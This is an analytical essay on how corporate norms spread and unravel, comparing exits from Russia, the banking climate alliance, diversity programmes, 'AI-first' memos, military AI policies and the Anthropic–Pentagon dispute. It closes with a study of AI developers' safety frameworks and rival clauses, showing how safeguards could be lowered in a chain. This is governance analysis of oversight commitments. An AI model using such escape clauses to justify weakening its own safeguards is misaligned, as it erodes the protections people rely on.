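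Almost any company could announce that it was leaving Russia, but the ones that did leave mostly had small businesses there. They had earned only 6.5% of the pre-tax profit that EU and G7 companies made in Russia, according to Oman Observer's *Only 8.5% of Western firms have left Russia*. AI companies could follow the same pattern, where those with the least revenue at stake are the ones that hold back a model.

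This case makes it easier to study whether executives copied each other, because researchers ran an experiment while companies were still deciding. *Peer conformity and competition shape how business managers evaluate withdrawals from Russia* (Davis, Li and Miyano, 2024) surveyed 2,100 Japanese managers in May 2022, all at branch-manager level or above in companies with at least 100 employees. Every manager read a short description of the invasion and the sanctions. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that American companies such as Nike and Microsoft had stopped selling in Russia. A third group read this and a list of companies from other countries that were withdrawing, including Toyota and BMW. A fourth group read all of that and then learned that many Chinese companies were staying. The managers then rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that Japanese companies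 should withdraw.

News about American companies alone had no clear effect. The longer list raised support for leaving by 0.14 points, and the news that Chinese companies were staying cut it by 0.20, enough to cancel the gain. Both effects are small. About 62% of the control group already wanted Japanese companies to leave and fewer than 2% were against it, so few people were left to persuade.

The effects also differed between managers. The longer list raised support by 0.32 points among managers whose companies did business abroad, while those at purely domestic companies did not respond. Among the most senior managers, who are the closest to being chief executives, Davis and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of peers leaving, but the effect of Chinese rivals staying was about as large as before. This subgroup is smaller, so the study could have missed a modest peer effect. An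 American AI executive who is thinking about slowing down while Chinese developers carry on faces much the same choice as a manager deciding whether to leave while Chinese rivals stay.

Some managers also read that the departing companies were worried about their reputations. Davis and colleagues expected this to increase support for leaving, but it lowered support by 0.26 points, whether managers had read the short list or the long one. They suggest that managers took this motive as a reassuring sign that sanctions and business risks might not be so serious. Managers seem to have copied their peers more for information than for approval, and a peer's stated motive can make others less likely to follow.

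The experiment measured opinions about Japanese companies in general, not decisions, so it doesn't show how many real exits were due to copying. One consultant in Tokyo recalled that Japanese companies flooded him with questions about what other companies were doing. The clothing chain Uniqlo announced its withdrawal soon after its chairman had defended staying on the grounds that clothes are a necessity of life, but there was a consumer backlash in between. The invasion was a huge shock to all companies at once, and together with sanctions on trade and finance, it would have driven many out even if they had known nothing about each other. Copying probably had more influence on when companies announced their exits and what they said than on whether they sold.

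### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. In October 2021, DBS became the first Singaporean bank to join, and its two main local rivals followed a year later. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

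Major banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024 because they feared antitrust lawsuits, and more left after Trump took office in January 2025 (Singapore Law Watch, 2025). The departures began in the United States and spread to Canada (ESG Dive, 2025). In April 2025 the alliance gave members more flexibility in how they set climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), and it also dropped one of its membership requirements that year. In August it paused its work and asked the remaining banks to vote on whether it should stop being a membership organisation. They voted yes, and it closed on October 3.

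Loosening the rules did not keep banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which makes sense if they feared membership itself. *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that belonging to the alliance breached antitrust law. A bank that stayed under the weaker rules still belonged to a group with its competitors, and fewer of them remained. Weakening an AI safety pact would probably also fail to hold it together if the objection is to the pact itself.

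The order in which the banks left fits both explanations. American banks were the most exposed to American lawmakers and to the election result, so they would have left first even if no bank was watching the others. Canadian banks may have copied them, or may have worried about their own business in the United States. To separate the two explanations, we would need a bank that left without such exposure or stayed despite it, and a dated record of when each board decided. Most likely, the election and the antitrust threat prompted the first banks to leave, and each departure then made staying look odder and riskier for the rest.

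A sister group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, depended heavily on BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, roughly as a treaty depends on a "critical state." The group suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. When it finished reviewing its rules in October, it no longer asked members to commit to the 2050 goal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

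Banks' conduct changed much less than their alliance memberships. In early 2025 Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal and its 2030 targets, but the other five major American banks kept theirs after leaving, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, had already judged those targets too weak to meet global climate goals, and says the banks kept pouring money into new fossil fuel projects throughout. We can therefore infer little about lending from the end of the alliance, partly because joining it had changed lending so little. The Singaporean banks said they would continue their net-zero plans without it.

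### Corporate diversity programmes

Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes aim to hire, keep and promote people from groups that have been scarce in a company's workforce or its top ranks. Corporate talk of DEI spread quickly after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020. Uber pledged to become "an anti-racist company", and Best Buy promised to address racial inequities. Mentions of DEI in company filings accelerated that year and peaked in 2022, when over 90% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had such language in their annual reports. These New York Times figures are quoted in *DEI is Being Written Out of Corporate Filings* (2025), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air. Some pledges included numerical targets, such as Hilton's aim to have 25% ethnic minorities in its American leadership and equal numbers of men and women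 in its leadership worldwide by 2027.

The retreat left a clear trail in the annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator:

| Measure | Before | Early 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 reports that use "DEI" or similar terms | 90% in 2024 | 34% | 8% in early 2026 |
| S&P 500 reports with any diversity disclosure | 97% in 2024 | 78% | 55% in early 2026 |
| S&P 500 reports with details of diversity goals | 20% in 2024 | 5% | – |
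| Top 100 companies that tie executive pay to diversity goals | 83% in 2023 | – | 45% in 2025 |

The 2024 and 2026 figures in the first two rows come from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*. The early-2025 counts and the row on goals come from a study by the law firm Orrick, as reported in the Center On Executive Compensation's *2025 Disclosures*. The pay figures are from Governance Intelligence.

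The first three rows measure wording, and a company can delete "DEI" from a report without ending any programmes. The New York Times Company changed the wording of its report, but a spokesperson said it still had the same programmes as the year before, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How corporate America is backsliding on DEI*. Bloomberg Government's *DEI Chatter Plummets Among Previously Vocal Corporate Advocates* found that Hilton's targets have been missing from its filings since 2024, but that its policy statement still mentions employee resource groups and efforts to buy from a wider range of suppliers.

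The row on pay is different because a bonus formula changes what an executive earns, so managers lose a personal reason to work on diversity when a board takes it out of the formula. By 2025 a majority of the top 100 companies no longer tied executive pay to diversity, and only 35% of the S&P 500 did. This is good evidence that practice changed as well as wording, though it doesn't directly show whether hiring or promotion changed. Outsiders also have less data to check this with, because the share of companies that publish figures on women in management fell in 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025), although most large companies still published some data on women.

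Much of the retreat looks like a response to a common shock. Stratton Craig's *Never Say DEI* (2025) describes how Trump ordered the end of all federal DEI programmes in January 2025 and urged private companies to follow, and how a run of corporate announcements came after. Companies also faced lawsuits and campaigns by right-wing activists, according to HR Brew's *As government pressure against DEI grows, companies go quiet* (2025). In filings by S&P 1500 companies, the Institute for Sustainable Finance found that average mentions of DEI terms fell by nearly 25% between 2024 and 2025. They fell in every industry and in both Republican and Democratic states. If companies had mainly been copying their neighbours and direct rivals, the decline would probably have been less even, with some industries dropping the terms early and others barely changing.

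But the retreat began before the election. The use of diversity goals in executive pay had fallen for three years in a row by 2025, and in June 2023 the Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious university admissions. That ruling did not cover employers, but their lawyers could see from it which way the courts were leaning. Copying probably sped up the retreat too. The Spokesman-Review points out that companies often adopt management fashions because others have, and drop them as soon as they attract criticism or legal trouble. Orrick's counts may even have contributed, because a general counsel who reads that two-thirds of large companies have stopped using a word would conclude that the word is risky and that one more deletion will go unnoticed.

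Companies' statements about diversity changed more than their practices did. Some companies promised more in 2020 than they later delivered, and some that stopped discussing diversity in 2025 kept more of their practices than they disclosed. Anyone who relied only on annual reports would have overestimated both the progress by 2022 and the decline by 2026. The written safety policies of AI companies could mislead readers in the same way.

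### How fast each norm moved

The table compares the four cases. The "first move" is the first in the episode described, so for the councils it is Frazier's resignation, not Kalanick's six months earlier.

| Case | First move to majority | First exit to collapse | Did a law hold the norm in place? | How far practice followed the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory councils, 2017 | About 2 days, through a joint decision | About 2 days for the old norm of serving | No | Fully, since resigning was the practice, but three former members were advising again by March 2019 |
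| Exits from Russia, 2022 | Over 750 announcements in 9 weeks; completed exits never reached a majority | No collapse by early 2023, but divestment had stalled | Partly: sanctions restricted trade and finance but left most sales of subsidiaries to the owners | Little: 8.5% had divested after 9 months |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021–2025 | Never, by assets: it peaked at just over 40% | About 10 months | No, and the threat of antitrust cases worked against it | Little: most big US banks kept their own targets, and fossil fuel lending continued throughout |
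| Diversity programmes, 2020–2026 | At most 2 years, to over 90% of the S&P 500 | About 1 year for the word "DEI"; about 2 years for the pay link at the top 100 companies | No, and federal pressure worked against it from January 2025 | Partly, in both directions |

The councils moved fastest, but they were also the easiest case. A member could resign in one sentence, the resignation took effect once it was public, and no competitor gained a customer. Selling a subsidiary or refusing to finance a pipeline takes months and can send business to a rival, and practice lagged furthest behind in those two cases. Delaying an AI model is similar to them, because the company gives up revenue every week the delay lasts.

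Government pressure seems to matter more than the age of a norm. The banking alliance had lasted more than three years, and diversity language rather longer, when the US government turned against them. Both collapsed within about a year. Neither had a law behind it, but the comparison can't show that a law would have saved them, because no law fully protected the norm in any of the four cases.

These cases are famous because so many executives moved, so they can't show how often one executive moves and nobody follows. The 2017 councils provide a partial example. Iger and Musk, who ran two of the best-known companies in the world, left the same councils on the same day over an issue on which most of their colleagues agreed with them, but nobody else resigned for the next ten weeks.

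## How leaders' statements widened what AI companies deploy

Public examples can loosen an industry's norms as well as tighten them. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling his staff to use AI by default, and several other chief executives published similar memos within weeks. Between 2024 and 2026, leading AI developers went from banning military use of their models to arguing with the Pentagon over two exceptions. In both cases, executives may have taken their peers' actions as permission to do the same. A common shock could also have caused both changes, such as a better model, a new government or a big customer with a new demand. Or companies in similar situations may have independently reached the same conclusion about what would be profitable.

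### Memos on using AI by default

Lütke sent the memo to Shopify's staff in late March and posted it on X on April 7, saying it was leaking anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*. Everyone, including executives, had to use AI, and performance reviews would cover how they used it. The rule that drew the most attention required teams to show why AI could not do the work before asking for more people. Goldman (2025) argued in *Shopify is saying the quiet part out loud* that AI was already replacing new hires and that most chief executives would not yet admit it.

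On April 28, Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning app Duolingo, posted an "AI-first" memo on LinkedIn. Two of its rules, which the programmer Willison (2025) copied onto his blog, closely match Shopify's. Duolingo would count AI use in performance reviews, and a team could add people only if it could not automate more of its work. Von Ahn went further than Lütke by saying that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. The newsletter Every (2025) lists Box, a cloud storage company, and Walleye Capital, an investment firm, among the companies that issued similar memos within weeks of Shopify's.

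Every also lists Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, but Fiverr may not have been following anyone. Its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, released his memo hours before Lütke posted his, according to an email that HR Dive received. Kaufman told his staff that it made no sense to hire more people before they had learned to do more with what they had, which is nearly Shopify's rule. He could have heard about Lütke's memo, which had been circulating inside Shopify for days. If he hadn't, the two executives reached the same position independently within a fortnight.

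Even so, Kaufman's own explanation suggests that his peers influenced him. He told Goldman that the idea had been building for quite a while, and that he had recently met many chief executives. "There was a sense that this is becoming the consensus," he said. If that is right, he learned his peers' views in private conversations before any of them had published a memo.

Companies also had commercial reasons to issue the memos. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, says in Tech Brew's *Why companies are declaring themselves ‘AI-first’* (2025) that Shopify faced heavy competition from newer AI companies such as Lovable and had to adapt. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Tech Brew that the memos were partly a signal to investors, and that many companies were privately thinking along the same lines. Dash (2025) is less charitable in *AI First Is the New Return to Office*,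 asking whether anyone's boss ever had to send a memo demanding that they use a smartphone. If the tools were as useful as the memos implied, staff would presumably have adopted them without being assessed on it in performance reviews.

### The backlash against Duolingo

Duolingo had a much harder time than Shopify, which went first, and this suggests that permission from peers had not lowered the penalty for this kind of statement. Users left one-star reviews and promised to cancel their subscriptions, and one wrote that "AI first means people last", as Braun (2025) reports in *Duolingo’s CEO outlined his plan to become an ‘AI-first’ company*. Von Ahn told the Financial Times that he had not expected so much anger. He said that "every tech company is doing similar things" but that Duolingo had been open about it.

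The comparison is imperfect because Duolingo sells to the public while Shopify sells mainly to merchants, and because von Ahn had also named a group of people who would lose work. Still, it suggests that a leader's statement can make a practice acceptable to one audience but not another. Lütke's memo may have reassured other executives and their investors without making language learners any more forgiving.

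Von Ahn retreated in late May, about four weeks after the memo, writing that he did not see AI as replacing what employees do and that Duolingo was still hiring "at the same speed as before" (Willison, 2025). By August he was insisting that the company had never laid off full-time staff and did not plan to, though the number of contractors would vary with its needs (Fortune, 2025). He changed mostly his emphasis and did not withdraw his original threat, which had been to contractors.

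Other companies seem to have learned from this to keep giving such orders, but quietly. People in the technology industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that by July some firms were giving similar orders privately.

### Do executives adopt AI because rivals do?

IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) reports that 64% of the 2,000 chief executives surveyed said the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The executives also said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM collected the answers between February and April 2025, mostly before Lütke's and von Ahn's memos, so the memos can't have created this fear of falling behind.

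Estimates of how often competitive pressure drives AI adoption vary widely. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives and managers, 58% of the businesses using AI had started because of pressure from competitors, according to Tech.co's *58% of Businesses Using AI Motivated by “Pressure from Competitors”*. In a poll by the consultancy BCG, far fewer chief executives said they felt pressed to act or risk falling behind: 23% in the United States, 26% in Britain, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India, according to the website State of AI. The questions differ, which probably explains much of the gap. Executives can agree that fear of rivals drives some spending without saying it drives their own AI plans.

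BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* suggests that Western executives feel more pressure because investors there watch short-term results more closely. If so, some apparent copying between companies is a response to shareholders they have in common.

Executives may also overestimate each other. In a survey of 900 chief executives, 56% believed their competitors had stronger AI strategies than their own, according to Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs*. They may be comparing rivals' announcements with the confusion inside their own companies, though most of them could be right if a few companies are far ahead of the rest.

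Some evidence for peer pressure is weaker than it looks. Wilkins's *CEOs Say Yeah, AI Might Be a Bubble* describes a KPMG poll of 100 chief executives in which a quarter thought that AI spending was a bubble and 80% planned to spend anyway. The headline attributes this to their friends' influence. But as few as five of the 100 may have held both views, and neither answer was about what their friends were doing.

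The surveys and Kaufman's remark suggest that competition and a shared sense of what AI could now do had already changed companies' plans by April 2025. Lütke's memo most likely changed how openly other executives stated those plans and the wording they used. The best evidence for this is the overlap between Shopify's rules and Duolingo's, which came three weeks apart.

### How military use became acceptable

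Shopify and Duolingo mostly use AI that other companies build. AI developers decide which uses to allow, and three of them changed their written rules on military work within thirteen months.

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. On November 4, 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, although its terms had ruled out military use. On February 4, 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made that pledge in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, and argued in it that democracies should lead AI development.

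A change of government can explain only Google's decision. OpenAI changed its policy ten months before the 2024 presidential election and Meta did so the day before it, while Google acted two weeks after Trump took office. Meta also had its own reason to act, because news had broken days earlier that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama. Meta's ban was therefore keeping out American agencies without stopping Chinese ones.

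Google's timing fits permission better than the other two. Google had the most public pledge and the best-known staff revolt, so it risked the most criticism by moving first, and by February 2025 two large rivals had already moved. But the dates fit equally well with Google waiting for a friendlier administration. Distinguishing these explanations would require internal documents showing whether Google's leaders discussed OpenAI and Meta before deciding, or a rival that kept its ban under the same government.

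Anthropic comes closest to being that rival, but it had loosened its terms too. It allowed national security work and kept contractual bans on only two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) notes that Claude was the first model the military integrated into its most sensitive work. By 2026 even the developer with the strictest public limits allowed military use, which OpenAI had forbidden altogether in 2023.

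### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to remove those exceptions. It began objecting to the company's terms around September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most of the other dates below come from Bot Mutiny's account of the case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, orders "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts |
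| February 24 | Hegseth gives Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | Sam Altman tells OpenAI's staff that he shares Anthropic's limits; Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic; within hours OpenAI makes its own deal with the Pentagon |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally labels Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |
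| August 27 | A federal judge in California strikes down one version of the label |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds another version, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, as Bond and Brumfiel (2026) report in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*. So the dispute was largely about who decides how the military uses AI. It grew worse after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

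Anthropic was the first American company to receive the supply chain risk label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in military work, so Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract.

### How OpenAI and other rivals responded

For part of one day, a norm of restraint seemed to be spreading. Axios pointed out that if Google and others joined Altman, the Pentagon would struggle to replace Claude, and the top AI leaders would be taking their first collective stand on how the government may use their products. OpenAI's deal that evening removed most of the pressure on the Pentagon by giving it another supplier.

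Altman did not see this as breaking ranks. He said the contract protected the same limits and asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the models run only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones, and that OpenAI checks their use with its own software. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. According to The Decoder, the phrase leaves plenty of room for uses that OpenAI dislikes, since they may still be legal.

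The public took Anthropic's side, and users pushed the Claude app above ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store. The following Monday, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy", according to TechCentral.ie. Amodei called Altman "mendacious" in a memo that week.

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic more openly than their employers did. They filed a brief in their personal capacities, and several trade associations also filed in support, but neither OpenAI nor Google appears under its own name in the list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play* (Dobrygowski, 2026) describes a wider coalition of large technology platforms, researchers and theologians behind Anthropic's lawsuits. Some of that support probably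 came from concern about government power over contractors, which worries even companies that have never thought about autonomous weapons.

The dates suggest that customer demand was the main cause of the new contract terms. Before Altman took any public position in the dispute, the Pentagon had objected for months and Hegseth had issued his January order, which applied to AI contracts in general. OpenAI also reached its deal hours after the government dropped its competitor, which fits ordinary commercial opportunism. Permission from a peer best explains Altman's memo to his staff, which came a day after Anthropic's refusal and used Anthropic's "red lines" as the reference point. Anthropic's example therefore seems to have influenced Altman's statements more than OpenAI's contract.

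### Where the court cases stand

The two courts disagree about why the government punished Anthropic. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which a department that truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to do, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

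The appeals court in Washington applied a different law with a broader definition of risk. Its majority held that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company said about AI safety. Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Whether executives stay silent could depend on which court is right. If Lin is right, criticism itself brings punishment, and other leaders have reason to hide their views. If the appeals court is right, executives can criticise the government freely as long as they sign the contract. Either way, refusing a term now looks more dangerous than it did in January 2026. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking the label. The majority's reasoning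 seems to apply to OpenAI too, since its safeguards can also block what the Pentagon asks for.

In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the label upheld in September remains in effect.

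### Why executives stopped predicting job losses

The change in talk about jobs ran in the opposite direction from the memos. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collects statements from before and after:

| Executive | Before | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop" (2023) | "Delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs |
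| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI tools are "fundamentally labor-replacing" (2024) | AI will automate tasks, which "does not mean jobs" |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | Companies should "really be straight up" about who may lose work (2025) | Some of the talk is "not necessarily responsible" |

Altman said he changed his mind because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. If he meant it, that was a good reason. A failed forecast explains Suleyman's change less well. Early in 2026 he said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, but he began softening this claim long before that period was up, so he can't have been reacting to a forecast that had already failed. He now points out, correctly, that he said "tasks" the first time. Lehane later spoke about the consequences of making such claims, but gave no new evidence about whether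 they were true.

Shared outside pressure explains the timing better than executives following one another. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Gizmodo, more than half of Americans feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work, and in an NBC poll only 26% viewed AI positively. Local campaigns were blocking data centers that the companies needed, and Anthropic and OpenAI had filed to go public. These pressures gave all the executives a reason to sound reassuring at the same time, whether or not a rival had done so first. Peers may have mattered later, because an executive who kept predicting mass layoffs would have stood out more as others stopped.

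Companies' plans show less sign of change. In BCG's poll, companies expected to double their AI spending in 2026, from 0.8% of revenue to about 1.7%. Chief executives in a 2026 IBM survey expected AI to make 48% of operational decisions without human intervention by 2030, up from 25%. But half of the chief executives in a survey by the advisory firm Teneo were prioritising AI that augments workers in 2026, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *CEOs to double down on AI spending in 2026*. In the survey of 900 chief executives, confidence in deploying AI agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year.

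These surveys mostly cover companies that buy AI, and none of their figures measures how many people an employer planned to dismiss before or after the change in tone. BCG published its results in January 2026, too early to reflect any change of plans that spring. A better test would compare a company's hiring targets from both periods, or check whether Shopify's managers still have to prove that AI can't do a job before they fill it.

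Some companies have changed their practices. According to Tech Brew, the Swedish payments company Klarna had paused hiring in 2024 because AI was replacing its customer service agents, but by May 2025 it was preparing to recruit again so that customers could reach a person. This was about a year before the leaders of the AI companies changed their tone. Meta, by contrast, was recording how its employees worked in 2026 to train models to do the same tasks. In leaked audio, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly said the company had chosen its employees for this because they are "really smart people".

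## How written safety commitments were loosened

While AI developers were relaxing their rules on military work, they were also promising in writing to test their models, protect them and, if necessary, hold them back. These promises spread between 2023 and early 2025, but the leading companies began loosening them in late 2024. The documents are dated and precisely worded, so they show when each company changed its commitments more reliably than speeches do.

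### How the commitments spread

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included red-teaming their models, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

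The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to a company that stayed just behind the leader. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

A safety framework is more specific than a pledge, because the company names the dangerous abilities in advance and sets out what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on September 19 of that year. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". Google DeepMind announced its framework on May 17, 2024, eight months after Anthropic's (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

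At the Seoul summit that same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Only those three had already released detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, METR listed twelve frameworks, including those of Meta and the South Korean internet company Naver.

The adoption of these frameworks looks like the spread of a norm, helped by pressure from outside the companies. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", but METR had also pitched the idea to developers, and governments then asked for frameworks at a summit where a refusal would have been conspicuous. Some companies did the minimum. xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version only that August, six months after its deadline. Gallagher describes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,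 written for the Midas Project, which tracks such policies.

### How a capability limit works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, shows how a capability limit works in practice.

OpenAI first runs automated tests that indirectly measure a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, having decided beforehand which scores suggest danger. Staff report the results to an internal safety committee, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper testing, for example by outside experts or in a biology laboratory. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Staff then write a second report on how well the safeguards work, the committee makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

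The company therefore chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result. Even a company acting in good faith may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help with chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, and after paying for a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this a "grey zone". A company in that position has reached its own limit but has little evidence to convince a rival or a legislator.

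### How a rival clause works

A rival clause is a term in a safety policy that lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor proceeds without comparable ones. The idea dates from the start of the frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR to develop them and later joined Anthropic, quotes METR's original proposal from 2023. The proposal allowed a developer to continue if rivals' progress was itself unacceptably dangerous and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

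The three leading companies ended up with different terms. The February version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had the vaguest terms. By September 2025, the company had replaced them with a more specific test, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps. The Anthropic terms below come from the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Policy | Condition concerning rivals | What follows | Limits |
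|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk | It must rigorously confirm the facts, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies don't adopt similar protocols | Its own adoption "may depend" on theirs | None stated |
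| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026 | Publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Google may judge that its own release adds little risk | The remaining risk must be acceptable in Google's judgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic must match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does | It needs strong evidence about every such competitor |

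Anthropic's terms have a similar effect to a rival clause, though they look like the opposite. Anthropic's duty to be careful applies only if all its close competitors are careful too, so a single careless one removes it. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. Both promises cover "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances.

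Google's security terms go furthest in using other companies' practices as the standard. Google can treat its protection against model theft as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every company used that test and one weakened its protection, the standard would drop for all of them.

### A chain of releases

These terms are all thresholds of the kind Granovetter described, except that the companies have written them down. Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, all protect their models at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Cedar is willing to cut its safeguards. Birch's policy lets it relax its safeguards if one rival has done so, and Ash's policy lets it relax if two have. Both must remain more protective than any rival they cite to justify this.

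| Step | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cedar releases a model with weak safeguards | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Birch invokes its clause | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Ash invokes its clause | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Nobody at Ash or Birch decided that level 8 was too strict. If Birch had kept to level 8, Ash would have had to do the same. OpenAI's actual wording is more fragile than Ash's, because any single frontier developer can trigger it. If Ash and Birch both used that wording, Cedar would release both companies from their commitments at once.

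The requirement to add no meaningful risk may not stop the chain either. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% at the start and 5% after Cedar's release. Birch's cut raises it to 5.5%, and Ash's raises it to 6%. Birch and Ash can each argue that half a percentage point is small compared with 5%, but together they have added one percentage point, which equals the total risk before Cedar's release.

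The best part of OpenAI's clause is its promise to stay above the careless rival. The promise sets a minimum, so if Cedar went back to level 8, a company bound by it would have to move back up too. But the least careful company determines how high that minimum is.

No company is publicly known to have invoked a rival clause. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, but Google might not. Google can weigh rivals' safeguards as one factor in an ordinary release decision, which outsiders could easily miss. Anthropic's earlier policy also had an escape clause, and Karnofsky considered keeping the old promises until the company needed to use it. He decided against this because he expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and that other developers would learn they could scrap such promises whenever they became inconvenient.

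### What Anthropic changed in 2026

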